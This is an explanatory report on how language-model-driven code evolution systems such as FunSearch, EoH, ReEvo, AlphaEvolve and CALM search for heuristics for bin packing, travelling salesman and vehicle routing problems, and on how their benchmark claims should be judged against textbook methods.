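# Can language models that evolve program code discover research-grade heuristics on their own?

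## Heuristics for combinatorial problems, and what would count as research-grade

A combinatorial problem asks for the best arrangement from a finite but enormous set, such as the shortest tour through a list of cities or the fewest boxes that will hold a shipment. Computers rarely have time to compare every arrangement, so people use heuristics, which are procedures that find good solutions quickly without guaranteeing the best one. Specialists have designed heuristics by hand for decades. Since 2023 researchers have also produced them by code evolution, a search in which a language model proposes programs, a scoring program ranks them on test cases, and the better ones are used to generate the next round of proposals. Some of the resulting heuristics reportedly beat the best human-made methods. To judge these reports, readers need to know something about the problems, how specialists measure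 a heuristic, and how well computers could already design heuristics before language models.

### Three problems that recur

Bin packing means fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the offline version, the whole list of items is known before packing begins. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each must be placed permanently before the next appears. *Exploring Hyper-heuristic Methodologies with Genetic Programming* (Burke, Hyde and colleagues, 2009) gives a small online example. Bins hold 15 units, five open bins have 3, 2, 7, 6 and 4 units free, and an item of size 2 arrives. The "first fit" rule puts it in the earliest-opened bin with room, here the first, leaving 1 unit free. "Best fit" puts it in the fullest bin with room, here the second, filling it exactly. Which choice is better depends on the items still to come. Neither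 rule needs more than 1.7 times the minimum number of bins, though both reach that limit on some item lists. Offline, sorting the items from large to small before running first fit lowers the worst case to roughly 11/9 of the minimum.

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. With N cities there are (N − 1)!/2 different tours, or 12 for five cities and about 61 million billion for twenty.

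In capacitated vehicle routing, identical vehicles start from a depot and serve customers with known demands. The goal is to minimise the total distance without loading any vehicle beyond its capacity. Deciding which customers share a vehicle resembles bin packing, and ordering the stops on each route is a travelling salesman problem. Much research on it uses the instances (specific cases with the numbers filled in) that Uchoa, Pecin and colleagues (2014) published in *New Benchmark Instances for the Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem*. These instances have from 100 to 1,000 customers. They were created because the older sets had become too easy, or were too artificial or too uniform to resemble real applications.

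All three problems are NP-hard. No known method solves every instance optimally in a time that grows only moderately with its size (as the square or cube of the number of cities, for example), and no such method exists if P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Johnson and McGeoch (1995), in *The Traveling Salesman Problem*, describe the two remaining options as heuristics that quickly come close to the optimum and exact algorithms that do well on realistic instances but may fail on the worst ones.

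Exact methods can solve larger problems than the word "hard" suggests. By 1994 researchers had solved a travelling salesman instance of 7,397 cities, using three to four years of processor time, and much larger instances have been solved since. Vehicle routing is harder to solve exactly. According to CVRPLib's *Updates*, the change log of the public archive of routing instances, Zhengzhong You and Yu Yang proved in June 2025 that solutions to three instances from 2014, with 312, 358 and 383 customers, were optimal. A dispatcher who needs routes by the next morning will accept a good solution without proof that it is optimal.

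### Building a solution and improving one

A constructive heuristic builds a solution from nothing, one decision at a time. The simplest for the travelling salesman is nearest neighbour: from the current city, go to the closest one not yet visited. Take five cities with these distances in kilometres:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| B | | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| C | | | 13 | 13 |
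| D | | | | 24 |

Starting at A, nearest neighbour goes to B (7 km), then to C (14 km), then to D (13 km; E is equally close). Only E remains, 24 kilometres away, and the return to A is another 20. The tour A–B–C–D–E–A measures 78 kilometres. Choosing C over D at the second step saved one kilometre but led to the long leg from D to E.

An improvement heuristic starts from a complete solution and changes it to make it better. The classic case is 2-opt, which deletes two legs of a tour and reconnects the two loose pieces the other way round, and keeps the change if the tour gets shorter. Deleting B–C and D–E removes 14 + 24 = 38 kilometres. Reconnecting with B–D and C–E adds 15 + 13 = 28. The new tour, A–B–D–C–E–A, measures 68 kilometres, and none of the twelve possible tours is shorter. (On a map the two deleted legs cross each other, which is the typical flaw that 2-opt repairs.)

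The difference between the two kinds is just as clear on larger instances. Johnson and McGeoch tested heuristics on random points in the plane and compared each tour with the Held–Karp bound, a computable lower limit on tour length that is usually within about 1 per cent of the optimum. Nearest neighbour tours were 23 to 26 per cent longer than the bound, 2-opt tours about 5 per cent longer, and tours from 3-opt, which exchanges up to three legs at a time, about 3 per cent longer. The Lin–Kernighan method of 1973, which varies the number of legs it exchanges, typically came within 1 to 2 per cent of the optimum.

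The parts of an algorithm also interact in ways that are hard to predict. On instances of 1,000 cities, 2-opt improved nearest-neighbour tours from 25.9 per cent above the bound to 6.6 per cent. Johnson and McGeoch also started it from tours built by the Clarke–Wright savings heuristic, which begins with a separate round trip from a hub to every city and merges trips in order of the distance saved. Those tours started at 11.4 per cent above the bound, but 2-opt improved them only to 8.5 per cent. Their explanation is that a starting tour can be too good, leaving too few defects for local changes to exploit. A component that looks better in isolation may therefore make the whole algorithm worse. This matters for evolved code, which is very often one component of a larger algorithm.

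On its own, 2-opt stops at the first tour that no single exchange can shorten, even if a far better tour exists. A metaheuristic is a general strategy for continuing the search past such tours. In *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, Da Ros, Soprano and colleagues (2026) distinguish metaheuristics, which are independent of the particular problem, from heuristics, which are tailored to it. Simulated annealing, for instance, is a metaheuristic that sometimes accepts a change for the worse, but less often as the run goes on. Tabu search, another metaheuristic, temporarily forbids reversing recent changes.

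### Gaps and records

The usual yardstick for a solution is its optimality gap, the percentage by which its cost c exceeds a reference cost c_ref:

gap = 100 × (c − c_ref) / c_ref

For the five cities, nearest neighbour has a gap of 100 × (78 − 68)/68, or 14.7 per cent. The reference is the optimum if it is known. Otherwise it may be a lower bound, such as Held–Karp, or the best-known solution, which is the best recorded for a public benchmark instance. A negative gap against a best-known solution is a new record.

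A heuristic's reported gap from the optimum is only as accurate as the reference value used to calculate it. Johnson and McGeoch found papers that measured tours on random points against an estimate of the expected optimal length. The two most quoted estimates of a constant in the formula were 0.749 and 0.765, but later experiments found it to be near 0.7124. Many claims of closeness to the optimum were therefore too favourable by 5 per cent or more, which is enough to make a 2-opt tour look nearly optimal.

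A record on a benchmark instance is also limited evidence that a heuristic is good. A heuristic has to do well on new instances within a time limit, while a record is for a single instance and may have taken any amount of computing time and built on other people's solutions. CVRPLib accepts an improved solution from anyone once it passes a check, and requires a citable method only for a claim of optimality. In December 2023, for example, Keld Helsgaun lowered the best-known length for Flanders2, a very large instance, from 4,373,245 to 4,373,244 by merging two solutions that others had found earlier.

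### Automated design before language models

*Hyper-heuristics* (Burke, Gendreau and colleagues, 2013) traces the idea of letting a computer design heuristics to 1963, when Fisher and Thompson found that a random mixture of factory scheduling rules did better than any of the rules alone. The name "hyper-heuristic" dates from 2000 and covers methods that search among heuristics instead of among solutions. Some select from existing heuristics, while others generate new ones out of parts. An early generator, which Steven Minton described in 1996, assembled algorithms for a matching problem from templates. Its algorithms were competitive with those of three NASA programmers and often did better, so a machine could already outdo a few competent programmers on a narrow design task in the 1990s.

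Most generators have used genetic programming. It starts with a population of small random programs and scores each on training instances. It then builds the next population from the better ones through crossover, which swaps pieces between two programs, and mutation, which rewrites a piece at random. Burke, Hyde and colleagues describe using this for online bin packing. The programs were arithmetic formulas over the item's size S, the bin's capacity C and its current fullness F. People wrote a fixed loop that computed the formula for every open bin and put the item where the value was highest. For example, 1/(C − F − S) grows as the leftover space shrinks, so it reproduces best fit if division by zero returns a very large number. The search found formulas that beat best fit, and they still beat it on much larger instances of the same class.

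The loop is an example of a skeleton, the fixed, human-written part of an algorithm that calls the evolved function, and it limited which heuristics could evolve. An earlier version of the loop, which put the item into the first bin with a positive value, could express first fit but not best fit, while the later version could express best fit but not first fit. Burke, Hyde and colleagues add that a formula evolved in one skeleton is unlikely to do well in the other.

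The vocabulary mattered even more. For Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true/false values that make a logical formula true, Bader-El-Den and Poli broke known heuristics into pieces and built a grammar for genetic programming from them. In almost all their experiments, the initial random population already contained equivalents of the hand-made heuristics before any evolution, because the building blocks held the experts' knowledge. *Deep Insights into Automated Optimization with Large Language Models and Evolutionary Algorithms* (Yu and Liu, 2024) identifies this dependence on predefined components as the main constraint on hyper-heuristics, and Burke, Hyde and colleagues preferred to call their own method "semi-automated". A language model loosens the constraint because it writes ordinary code and can use any construct or trick that its training text contained. The use of language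 models for this began with Google DeepMind's FunSearch in 2023 and kept the skeleton and the scoring.

### Three tests for "research-grade"

"Research-grade" and "autonomously" have no settled meaning in this field, so this report defines both below. *Designing and Reporting on Computational Experiments with Heuristic Methods* (Barr, Golden and colleagues, 1995) offers a precedent for the first, saying that a heuristic makes a contribution if it is fast, accurate, robust, simple, high-impact, generalizable or innovative. One of these qualities can be enough for a useful paper. Here, a research-grade heuristic must pass all three of the report's tests, which draw on speed and accuracy, on robustness and range, and on innovation.

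Strength means that the heuristic matches the best published methods at equal running time. How strong a heuristic looks depends mostly on the baseline, the method it is compared with. Suppose a computer evolves a constructive heuristic that halves nearest neighbour's excess of about 25 per cent. It would only roughly match the savings heuristic, which dates from 1964 and has an excess of about 12 per cent, while 2-opt needs only a few more lines of code to reach 5 per cent. Equal time matters because more running time can yield better solutions. On a million cities, Johnson and McGeoch's computer needed two minutes for nearest neighbour and eleven for the savings heuristic. Most improvement methods also keep finding slightly better solutions for as long as they run.

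To count as general, a heuristic must work on instances unlike those used to find it, including other sizes and data with a different structure. A change of structure can reverse the ranking of two heuristics. On 1,000 random points in the plane, the savings heuristic produces tours 11.3 per cent above the lower bound, compared with 26.0 per cent for nearest neighbour. When Johnson and McGeoch replaced the points with a table of random distances, where a detour can be shorter than the direct route, nearest neighbour ended 240 per cent above the bound and the savings heuristic 980 per cent. Evolved heuristics show a milder form of this effect. In the bin-packing work, formulas evolved on a broad class of instances were more robust, while those evolved on a narrow class did better within it. A narrow formula may well be the right choice for a company whose instances all look alike, but it is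 worth less as a research result.

To be novel, a heuristic must contain an idea that specialists would count as new. No score measures this. Someone who knows the literature has to read the code and work out why it performs as it does, and even then two specialists may disagree on whether an unusual combination of familiar parts is an idea. Rediscovery clearly fails this test. With the earlier of the two bin-packing skeletons, for example, genetic programming produced a rule equivalent to first fit, which is general but decades old. Conversely, some programs gain their lead from well-chosen constants and contain nothing a specialist could apply to another problem.

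### Four questions about "autonomously"

A heuristic could pass all three tests and still owe most of its merit to people. How autonomous a discovery was depends on who chose the problem, wrote the scorer (the program that runs a candidate on instances and returns its score), supplied the skeleton or seed program from which the search started, and picked and interpreted the winner. In the bin-packing work of Burke, Hyde and colleagues, people did all of these things and the computer did the searching.

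As part of choosing the problem, somebody decides what the search ranges over, what counts as success and what information the search receives. These decisions make up the problem formulation, and a good one can turn an open-ended research question into a search for one short formula. In the bin-packing case, one of the decisions was that a formula needed only the bin's capacity, its fullness and the item's size as inputs.

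The choice of scorer matters because it guides the search. The number of bins is the obvious score for a packing, but so many packings use the same number that a search guided by it soon stalls. Burke, Hyde and colleagues therefore used a finer measure from earlier work by Falkenauer, 1 minus the average of (F/C)² over all bins, where F is the amount in a bin, C is its capacity, and lower scores are better. For example, if two bins of capacity 10 hold 14 units between them, filling them to 10 and 4 scores 0.42, while filling them to 7 and 7 scores 0.51. The measure favors the uneven packing because it keeps one large space open for later items. Human insight about packing therefore influences every step of the search.

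A skeleton or seed program can contribute far more to the final performance. If the search starts from a leading solver and changes one function, most of the performance comes from the original solver, so the fair measure of the discovery is the difference in performance between the modified and unmodified solvers.

Users of genetic programming also have to judge which program to keep, because each run returns a different best one. They run it many times and adjust the settings by trial and error. If they choose a program by its performance on the same instances they later report, its reported lead will be partly luck. Someone then has to explain what the chosen program does and for which instances it can be trusted, and any claim that it is new depends on that explanation.

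## How a language model evolves a program against a score

The published designs for code evolution use the same loop. They differ mainly in which programs they keep, what information about earlier attempts they give the model, and how much of the program the model may change.

### The search problem and the loop

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CALM*, state the search problem in a form that fits all the designs below. Take a set D of training instances. Running a program h on an instance x gives a solution h(x), and a function f gives that solution's cost, such as the length of a tour or the number of bins. The program's score is its average negative cost:

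g(h) = average of −f(h(x)) over all x in D

The search looks for the program with the highest score:

h* = argmax g(h) over all h in H

Here H is the set of programs that produce valid solutions. The minus sign is there so that higher scores are better.

A heuristic also has to work on new instances, so Yu, Yang and Fan (2026), in *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization*, define the true objective as an average over a wider population of instances. That average is unknown in practice, so the training score stands in for it, and a program can raise that score by fitting peculiarities of the training instances D. The space of candidate programs, H, is also narrower than it looks, because the skeleton fixes most of the program in advance.

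No formula leads from a program to a better one. Changing a single character can improve a rule, leave its behaviour unchanged or make it crash. The designs therefore rely on trial and selection:

```
store the seed program and its score in the database
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parents = select(database)
    prompt  = build(task, parents, feedback)
    child   = generate(model, prompt)
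    result  = run(child, training instances)
    if result is valid:
        store(database, child, score(result))
return the best program in the database
```

The prompt is the text the model receives. The scorer runs every program and the loop discards those that fail, so the model doesn't have to evaluate its own programs.

### One generation of a bin-packing rule

A small example of online bin packing shows one full pass through the loop. The parent rule and prompt layout come from published work, but the training instances, child program and scores are invented.

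Bins hold 10 units. The skeleton opens a new bin only if no open bin has room for the arriving item. Otherwise it calls a function `score(item, bins)`, where `bins` lists the free space in each open bin that has room, and puts the item into the bin with the highest value. The parent is best fit, which Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Heuristics*, write in one line:

```
def score(item, bins):
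    return item - bins
```

For an item of size 3, a bin with 4 units free gets −1 and a bin with 5 units free gets −2, so the item goes into the fuller bin.

Liu and colleagues build their prompts from five parts, and this example uses the same layout:

- a description of the task, including how the skeleton uses the function
- an instruction for the kind of change wanted, here to modify the parent so that it performs better
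- the form of the answer, which is a one-sentence description of the new rule followed by a Python function with a given name, inputs and output
- notes, such as a request to avoid random numbers
- the parent's description and code

Suppose the model proposes to fill a bin exactly where possible and otherwise to use the emptiest open bin. Its code gives 100 points to an exact fit and scores every other bin by the space that would remain:

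```
def score(item, bins):
    left = bins - item
    return np.where(left == 0, 100, left)
```

The scorer then runs both rules on three short lists of items:

| Items in order of arrival | Bins used by best fit | Bins used by the child |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 3, 4, 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 7, 6, 2, 3, 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 6, 5, 3, 5, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Score g** | **−2.67** | **−2.33** |

In the first list, the 6 and the 5 go into separate bins, leaving 4 and 5 units free. Best fit puts the 3 into the first bin, leaving 1 and 5. The 4 then goes into the second bin, and the 2 needs a third bin. The child puts the 3 into the second bin instead, leaving 4 and 2, which the last two items fill exactly. In the third list, the same choice is worse because the next item, a 5, no longer fits.

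The child has the better average, so the loop keeps it even though it did worse than best fit on the third list. If the database had room for only one program, the loop would lose best fit and its advantage on lists like the third. If the child had crashed or run past the time limit, the loop would have dropped it without a score.

Real training sets are much larger. Liu and colleagues use five instances of 5,000 items and score a rule by the average of L/n, where n is the number of bins it uses and L is a lower limit on the number needed. On the three lists above, this would give best fit 0.78 and the child 0.89. Burke and colleagues needed a finer measure than the bin count to guide their genetic programming, but with thousands of items per instance, the count is probably fine enough to show small improvements.

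### Separate populations: FunSearch

In December 2023, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced Google DeepMind's FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch evolves a single function inside a fixed program skeleton. The skeleton supplies the code that people already know how to write, so the model doesn't have to rewrite it and risk a mistake that would ruin the whole program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues acknowledge that the skeleton may also rule out some discoveries, but they found that it improved results overall.

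A search based only on the highest scores soon fills its database with near-copies of one program. FunSearch counters this with islands, which are separate populations that each start from a copy of the seed program. For bin packing, the seed is best fit. A search runs as follows:

1. The system picks an island at random and draws two programs from it.
2. It puts both into the prompt in order of score, with the worse one named version 0 and the better one version 1. Below them it adds the first line of an empty version 2.
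3. The model fills in version 2.
4. The scorer runs the new function within limits on time and memory. If the output is valid, the function joins the island its parents came from.
5. Every four hours, the system erases the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. It restarts each of them with the best program of a randomly chosen surviving island.

Drawing a program in step 1 also protects variety. Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have the same score on every training input. In the example above, best fit and first fit would share a group, because first fit also needs 3, 3 and 2 bins. The child would start a group of its own. The system draws a group first, with a probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a "temperature". If the scores of two groups differ by exactly T, the better group is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn.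 The temperature depends on n, the number of programs in the island:

T = T₀ × (1 − (n mod N)/N)

T₀ and N are fixed settings. The temperature falls as the island grows, so the search increasingly concentrates on its best groups. The temperature returns to T₀ each time the island gains another N programs. Within a group, the search is more likely to choose shorter programs.

The version numbers are the only feedback in the prompt. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model makes little use of context about the problem and mainly supplies varied, syntactically correct programs that sometimes contain an interesting idea, so they chose a fast model, Codey, over a slower and better one. A typical run used 15 processes to generate programs and 150 to score them.

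### Ideas alongside code: EoH

Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), designed by Liu and colleagues, stores each heuristic as a short verbal description, called a thought, together with its code and a score. The model writes the description first and then turns it into code. The model also writes the first population of N heuristics, so EoH needs no seed program.

The paper describes five prompt strategies, two for exploring and three for modifying:

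| Strategy | Parents in the prompt | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | five | design a heuristic as different from them as possible |
| E2 | five | find their common idea and build a new heuristic on it |
| M1 | one | modify it to perform better |
| M2 | one | change its numerical settings |
| M3 | one | find redundant parts and simplify the code |

In each generation, EoH uses every strategy N times, producing up to 5N new heuristics. It adds the valid ones to the population and keeps the best N. A heuristic of rank r becomes a parent with a probability proportional to 1/(r + N). With N = 20, these weights are 1/21 for the best heuristic and 1/40 for the worst, so the best is almost twice as likely to be chosen as the worst. EoH has no islands, so its variety has to come from this mild preference for better heuristics and from the two exploring strategies.

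Liu and colleagues tested how much the descriptions help on bin packing. They ran the full method and a version that stored only code three times each. The best rules from the full method used an average of 0.66 per cent more bins than the lower limit, compared with 2.57 per cent for the code-only version. The prompts include the parents' descriptions and code but, as Yu and colleagues point out, not their scores.

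### Written feedback: ReEvo

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReEvo*, add an explanation of why one program did better than another. ReEvo uses a language model in two roles, as a generator that writes heuristics and as a reflector that comments on them. The generator first writes a population from a description of the task, with or without a seed program. Each round then has five steps:

1. Selection draws pairs of parents at random from the programs that ran successfully. The two must have different scores, so ReEvo would never pair best fit with first fit on the three lists above.
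2. In short-term reflection, the reflector sees both programs, learns which did better and writes hints for improvement. For best fit and its child, a hint might be to save almost-full bins for items that complete them (an invented example).
3. In crossover, the generator writes a new heuristic from the two parents, their relative performance and the hints.
4. In long-term reflection, the reflector merges the new hints with those from earlier rounds into a running summary.
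5. In elitist mutation, the generator uses this summary to write several variants of the best heuristic so far.

Ye and colleagues tested whether reflection makes the search easier by following chains of 40 successive rewrites on the travelling salesman problem with 50 cities, three chains with reflection and three without. They measured how closely each program's score resembled the previous program's score. A close resemblance means small changes tend to have small effects, which makes gradual improvement possible. This measure, called correlation length, rose from 0.28 without reflection to 1.28 with it, and the average tour length fell from 12.08 to 6.53.

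The benefit was much smaller in the complete system. On 100 cities, removing the short-term reflections lengthened the average tour only from 8.40 to 8.46. Ye and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that hid the problem, such as by calling distances "edge attributes", so that the model could not just recall a known method. Removing the reflections then lengthened the average tour from 8.96 to 9.05, which is well within the variation between runs. Selection apparently makes up for most of the bad rewrites that reflection would have prevented.

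### Patches to whole programs: AlphaEvolve

FunSearch evolved Python functions of 10 to 20 lines. Its successor AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues presented in May 2025, can evolve hundreds of lines in any programming language and change several parts of a program together.

The user starts with a complete program, which can be very crude, and marks the blocks that the system may edit. The code outside these blocks acts as the skeleton. For each attempt, AlphaEvolve picks one program to improve and several others as inspiration. The prompt contains their code and scores, and can also include program outputs, equations or research papers. The model can also write extra instructions for later prompts, and the system evolves these instructions in a separate database.

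The model usually answers with a patch, which gives a passage to find and the text to replace it with. To turn best fit into the child above, a patch would quote the line `return item - bins` and supply the two new lines. This lets the model make a small change to a large program without copying the rest. Patches also build on one another. Novikov and colleagues print the changes that improved a search for matrix-multiplication methods over 15 successive mutations.

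AlphaEvolve originally combined two of Google's models. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the faster Gemini Flash supplied a wide range of ideas and the more capable Gemini Pro supplied depth. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* explains that users of the current commercial version can set each model's share of the calls. It also advises keeping background material below 200,000 tokens (pieces of words), because longer prompts lead to worse changes.

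Programs can be scored in stages, with each new program tested first on small or easy problems and then on harder ones only if it does well. The user can define several scores, and another language model can grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity. Novikov and colleagues found that using several scores often improved the result even when only one mattered. They suggest that programs that do well on different scores give the model more varied examples. The database combines islands with a method based on MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program for each combination of chosen traits, such as length and complexity.

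Google has not released AlphaEvolve's source code, but *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists open-source systems of the same kind, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

Other designers keep the editable pieces small but evolve several at once. *MuEvo* (2026) extends ReEvo's loop from one heuristic to several components of a solver. Yu and colleagues evolve the rule that builds a first solution together with the rule that decides which part of it to rework. This addresses the problem Johnson and McGeoch observed with 2-opt, where a better starting tour led to a worse final tour.

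*PACE* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of loss, which occurs when a search drops a weak program that contains a useful function. PACE stores such functions separately and inserts them into other programs. It records how often the resulting program beats its parent, and it tries functions with a good record more often. Functions with a short record still get some trials, because the system chooses by a random draw that allows for uncertainty.

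### Training the model during the search: CALM

In the designs so far, the prompts include better examples as the search goes on, but the language model itself doesn't change. CALM, the method of Huang and colleagues, also trains the model on the scored programs. Its loop resembles EoH's, with prompts to add or rewrite a component, combine two heuristics or simplify one. If the search stalls, CALM restarts from only the seed program and the best heuristic.

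In the training method, called GRPO, the model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides by the spread of the group's rewards, and adjusts the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

The reward depends on how the new heuristic compares with the best parent in the prompt. A strong parent makes a strong child easy to write, so rewarding the child's score alone would credit the model for work already done. The relative difference between the scores of child and parent is

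Δ = |g(child) − g(parent)| / min(|g(child)|, |g(parent)|), capped at 1

A better child earns 1 + Δ. In an earlier version of the paper, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave exact values for the other cases:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| better than the best parent | 1 to 2 |
| worse than the best parent | −0.375 × Δ |
| same score as one of the parents | −0.6 |
| uses random numbers | −0.75 |
| crashes or runs out of time | −0.85 |
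| badly formed function | −0.9 |
| no code | −0.95 |
| no description of the idea | −1 |

In the bin-packing example, Δ = (2.67 − 2.33)/2.33, or 0.14, so the child's reward would be 1.14. Suppose the model's other three answers to the same prompt were a copy of best fit and two programs that crash. Their rewards would be −0.6, −0.85 and −0.85, making the average of all four −0.29. Only the child is above average, so the update would favour answers like it. First fit is a different rule from best fit, but it would also receive −0.6 here because CALM identifies copies by their scores.

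Huang and colleagues trained about 1 per cent of the weights of a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card. On online bin packing, the average gap to the lower limit was 0.71 per cent with training and 1.78 per cent without. The same search using the more capable GPT-4o-mini without training reached 0.82 per cent. Each figure is an average of only three runs. Some of the improvement may come from fewer broken programs, since training rewarded the required format as well as quality.

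The results depended on how the reward was calculated. Huang and colleagues also tried rewarding each valid heuristic by its performance relative to the seed program instead of its parents. On the orienteering problem, which asks for the most valuable set of stops within a travel limit, this produced a gap of 21.3 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent with no training and 17.4 per cent with the original reward.

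### Model calls and evaluations

The reported size of a search varies widely:

| Design | Reported search effort | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | about 1,000,000 generated programs | Codey |
| EoH | about 2,000 model calls for bin packing | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| ReEvo | up to 100 evaluated programs, plus calls for reflection | GPT-3.5 Turbo and others |
| AlphaEvolve | thousands of generated programs | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro |
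| CALM | 2,000 model calls | Qwen2.5-7B |

EoH makes 2,000 calls because it runs for 20 generations and uses each of its five strategies 20 times per generation. Liu and colleagues present this as a large gain in efficiency over FunSearch's million calls. Google DeepMind used that many, but FunSearch's design may need far fewer. Huang and colleagues later ran both methods on online bin packing with GPT-4o-mini and comparable budgets of around 2,000 evaluations. FunSearch ended with an average gap of 0.99 per cent and EoH with 1.17 per cent. Much of the apparent gain in efficiency therefore seems to come from the choice of model and budget.

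A count for one run can also understate the total effort, because the outcome depends on chance. Only 4 of 140 runs found the record result in FunSearch's hardest mathematical test, but every run beat the baseline on bin packing.

Ye and colleagues argue that researchers should count evaluated programs instead of model calls. ReEvo's calls to GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about $0.0003 each, so a million cost about $300. Scoring the programs can be a much bigger constraint. One evaluation took over 20 minutes in their simplified chip-design problem, so 100 in sequence would take more than 33 hours. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate each program, but only because it needs fewer programs and can spread each evaluation over many machines.

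### What people supply

All five designs need a person to choose the problem, the training instances and the scorer. They differ in the other inputs:

| Design | Starting code | Fixed skeleton | Further human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | a seed function, which may be trivial | optional, but usually improves results | optional notes and helper functions |
| EoH | none required | the algorithm around the evolved function | task description; the function's name, inputs and output |
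| ReEvo | optional seed, trivial or expert | the algorithm around the evolved function | task description; the function's name, inputs and output |
| AlphaEvolve | a complete program with editable blocks | all code outside the blocks | optional instructions, equations and papers; choice of models |
| CALM | a seed function in the main experiments | the algorithm around the evolved function | task description; reward and restart settings |

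The designers of each system also wrote its prompt templates and selection rules, which users can normally reuse for new problems.

A search can build on methods that people supplied even when its entry under starting code is empty. For the travelling salesman problem, EoH works inside guided local search, an established method that changes the distances between cities whenever ordinary improvement gets stuck. People supplied this method and its two kinds of move, one of which is 2-opt, and the model wrote only the rule for changing the distances.

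A search can build on earlier discoveries if its starting code includes them. When Liu and colleagues added FunSearch's published bin-packing rule to EoH's first population, the average gap fell from 0.66 to 0.55 per cent. Novikov and colleagues found that adding their own ideas to AlphaEvolve's initial program improved the results for some matrix sizes, although most of their matrix results came from a simple starting program.

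AlphaEvolve's wider scope leaves its users with more decisions about how to formulate a problem. They can evolve a solution directly, a function that constructs one or an algorithm that searches for one, and Novikov and colleagues report that the best choice depends on the problem. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* specifies that the input code should already work correctly. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption software, describes a workflow that begins with a programmer providing expert instructions, example code and an evaluator.

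Getting these inputs right can take much longer than a single search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, found that experts spent many months refining their experiments. They often had to see the system's output before they discovered constraints they had not stated or learned which scoring rules led to valid solutions.

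## Benchmark experiments with evolved heuristics

Most of the evidence for code evolution comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers generate between a handful and a few dozen small random instances, run the search on them, and freeze the code of the best heuristic. They then test it on new instances, some larger, and compare its gaps with those of textbook rules and earlier code-evolution systems. The outcome depends heavily on whether the evolved code builds a solution or improves one, and even more on which methods the researchers include in the comparison.

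### Rules that build a solution

For online bin packing, Liu and colleagues took the best rule from an EoH search on five lists of 5,000 items and ran it on new lists of three lengths. The table gives the average excess over the lower limit on the number of bins, in per cent, for bins of capacity 100:

| Rule | 1,000 items | 5,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 5.32 | 4.40 | 4.44 |
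| Best fit | 4.87 | 4.08 | 4.09 |
| FunSearch's rule | 3.78 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| EoH's rule | 2.24 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

On the 5,000-item lists, best fit opens about 41 extra bins for every 1,000 in the lower limit, while both evolved rules open 8. CALM reached a similar 0.71 per cent in 2026. Part of the evolved rules' advantage comes from the searches having scored candidates on item sizes from the same distribution as the test lists, whereas best fit treats every stream of items alike. The comparison does not include a hand-made rule tuned to that distribution, which would be a fairer test.

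Constructive rules do much worse on routing. Zhao, Wang and Zeng (2026), in *G-LNS*, reran five earlier code-evolution systems with the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Two of them, MCTS-AHD and Evo-MCTS, organise their programs in a search tree. Each system evolved a rule for choosing the next step of a tour or route, and Zhao and colleagues tested the rules on 64 new random instances of each size. These are the average gaps over three searches, in per cent:

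| System | TSP, 50 cities | TSP, 100 | TSP, 200 | Vehicle routing, 50 customers | Vehicle routing, 100 | Vehicle routing, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 15.3 | 17.2 | 17.6 | 33.5 | 31.8 | 24.9 |
| EoH | 14.7 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 26.9 | 27.3 | 19.5 |
| ReEvo | 10.9 | 12.9 | 14.8 | 24.9 | 24.4 | 17.6 |
| MCTS-AHD | 11.2 | 12.0 | 13.2 | 23.9 | 23.8 | 16.4 |
| Evo-MCTS | 7.8 | 9.5 | 10.2 | 21.7 | 19.5 | 12.8 |

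(TSP stands for the travelling salesman problem.)

The newer systems clearly improve on FunSearch and EoH. But on the travelling salesman problem, even Evo-MCTS is at best a few percentage points ahead of the savings heuristic of 1964, whose tours have an excess length of about 12 per cent on larger random instances. Farthest insertion, another textbook rule, had an average excess of 8 per cent in Liu and colleagues' test on six public instances with 100 to 200 cities. Zhao and colleagues' comparison includes no hand-made constructive rules, so it does not show how the evolved heuristics compare with them.

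The form of the heuristic is probably more to blame than the language model, because a constructive rule can't undo an early mistake.

### Rules that improve a solution

EoH's results on the travelling salesman problem look far better because the evolved rule worked inside guided local search, which repeatedly revises a complete tour. Liu and colleagues evolved the rule on 64 random instances of 100 cities and allowed each test run up to 60 seconds. On the six public instances, the gaps ranged from 0 to 0.42 per cent and averaged 0.1 per cent. OR-Tools, Google's open-source optimisation software, averaged 0.9 per cent with the same time limit.

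Results were similar for flow-shop scheduling, in which every job passes through the same machines in the same order and the aim is to sequence the jobs so that the last one finishes as early as possible. Liu and colleagues evolved a rule on 64 random instances with 50 jobs and tested it on public instances with 20 to 100 jobs. Its schedules were 0.1 to 0.6 per cent longer than the reference values, compared with 2.1 to 5.5 per cent for NEH, a well-known constructive heuristic from 1983.

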